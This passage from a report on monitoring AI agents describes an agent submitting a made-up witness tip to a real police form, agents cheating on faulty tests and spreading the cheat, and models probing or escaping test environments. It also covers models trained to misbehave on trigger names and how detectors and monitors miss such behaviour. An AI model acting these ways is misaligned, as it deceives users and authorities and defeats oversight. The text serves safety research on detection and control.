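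Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained copies of each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They then fitted detectors to the activations from easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested whether the detectors could tell Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with names absent from the detectors' training data.

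The table shows AUROCs for three of the ten tasks, as the average over the detectors and the best result for any of them.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition, but detection was close to chance on city populations with Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. On some other tasks, Llama never learned to treat the names differently, so there was nothing to detect. That doesn't explain the poor results on sentiment, where its behaviour depended strongly on the name. The detectors also didn't complement one another much. Results from two common activation-based scores had a correlation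 of 0.97 across tasks and layers, and simply combining activations with a different kind of internal measurement didn't help.

Part of the success may come from recognising names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original single pair of names with the larger sets, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the researchers scored those questions separately. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 when the faulty rule and the correct method agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. With Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. The detectors therefore detected the unusual context or method about equally well whether or not it led to an error. An early warning about a faulty method would be useful, but the score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

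### A routine form on a real website

In October 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One category in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is submitting a sensitive form on a real site. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

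Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Police later found the tip marked as spam and confirmed it had never reached them. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

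Anthropic's account doesn't include a test of a novelty detector, so we can only infer how one would have scored this run. The agent was performing example tasks on random web pages, so filling in forms and visiting unfamiliar sites were both routine. A detector trained on such runs might well have given this one an ordinary score, though the submission would have stood out if none of the training runs had submitted anything.

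More generally, the danger depended on facts outside the text. If engineers had made an exact copy of the police site for testing, with the same address and form, the agent could have produced the same trajectory without any risk of misleading an investigation. Any detector that scores only the trajectory must give both runs the same score. To distinguish them, a monitor needs information about whether the site is real. It could also check whether the agent has any basis for what it writes, since a made-up witness statement is false on either site.

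### When cheating becomes the baseline

A novelty detector also depends on its training runs being safe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how quickly bad behaviour can become common among agents that share their work. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required them to report any task they couldn't complete.

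Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

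Vaid didn't test a novelty detector, so the consequences for monitoring are again an inference. Suppose a detector regularly refits its baseline to recent runs. The rarity of cheating adds −ln q to the surprise of a run, where q is the share of cheats in the baseline:

| Share of cheats in the baseline | Surprise of cheating (nats) | Surprise of honest work (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 3.9 | 0.02 |
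| 11% | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 94% | 0.06 | 2.8 |

As cheating spreads, it becomes less and less surprising. At 94%, an honest agent that reports the faulty test is the anomaly.

Removing the cheats from the baseline is difficult. Several detectors learn only from successful runs, but in Vaid's problems only cheats pass all the visible tests, so a baseline of passing runs would consist entirely of cheats. The filtering that McIntosh and Albu used on factory images relies on defects being rare, so it may not work when 30% of runs are defective. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also give a detector cleaner training data. Engineers could instead keep a fixed baseline of runs that people have checked, but harmless behaviour would then trigger alarms whenever the agents received new tools.

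Cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work.

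### Judging the action directly

A monitor can check for specified dangerous actions, no matter how common they are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action before it runs matters because some actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, can't be undone.

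Anthropic also searched old transcripts for a particular hazard after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts with such signs, or about 2%. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A web address counted as a sign however common such addresses were in the transcripts.

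Like any list of harms, these monitors can miss harms that aren't listed. A classifier for unexpected internet access might not have stopped the false police tip, because that agent's task was to use live web pages. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes a broader check called AlignmentCheck. A language model is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. This check applies directly to the stranger's email address, but it could miss an accidental deletion that serves the user's goal, or a harmful request from the user.

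Language models also make mistakes as judges. In Advani's tests, the best judge had an F1 of 0.95, slightly higher than Trajectory Guard's. But *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites other work by Advani on runs that falsely appear successful, where none of the five judges had an AUROC above 0.65 with any of five prompting strategies. An out-of-place step is probably easier to recognise than a plausible false report of success.

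Judges are also slower. Those that Advani called over the internet took 557 to 735 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. Engineers may want a fast monitor to select which runs a judge reviews, as in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. But the judge can't catch failures in runs the monitor doesn't send it. If the monitor used the surprise score from the office example, even a perfect judge would review only about one in a hundred of the runs with the wrong recipient.

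Engineers could instead choose which calls to review based on what each tool can do. Under the expected-harm rule, an email that could leak a customer list is worth checking even when a leak is unlikely, but a calendar lookup usually isn't. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a run, and three of them send data outside the company or delete files. At about 0.6 seconds per call, judging only those three would add about 2 seconds, while judging all 200 would add about 2 minutes.
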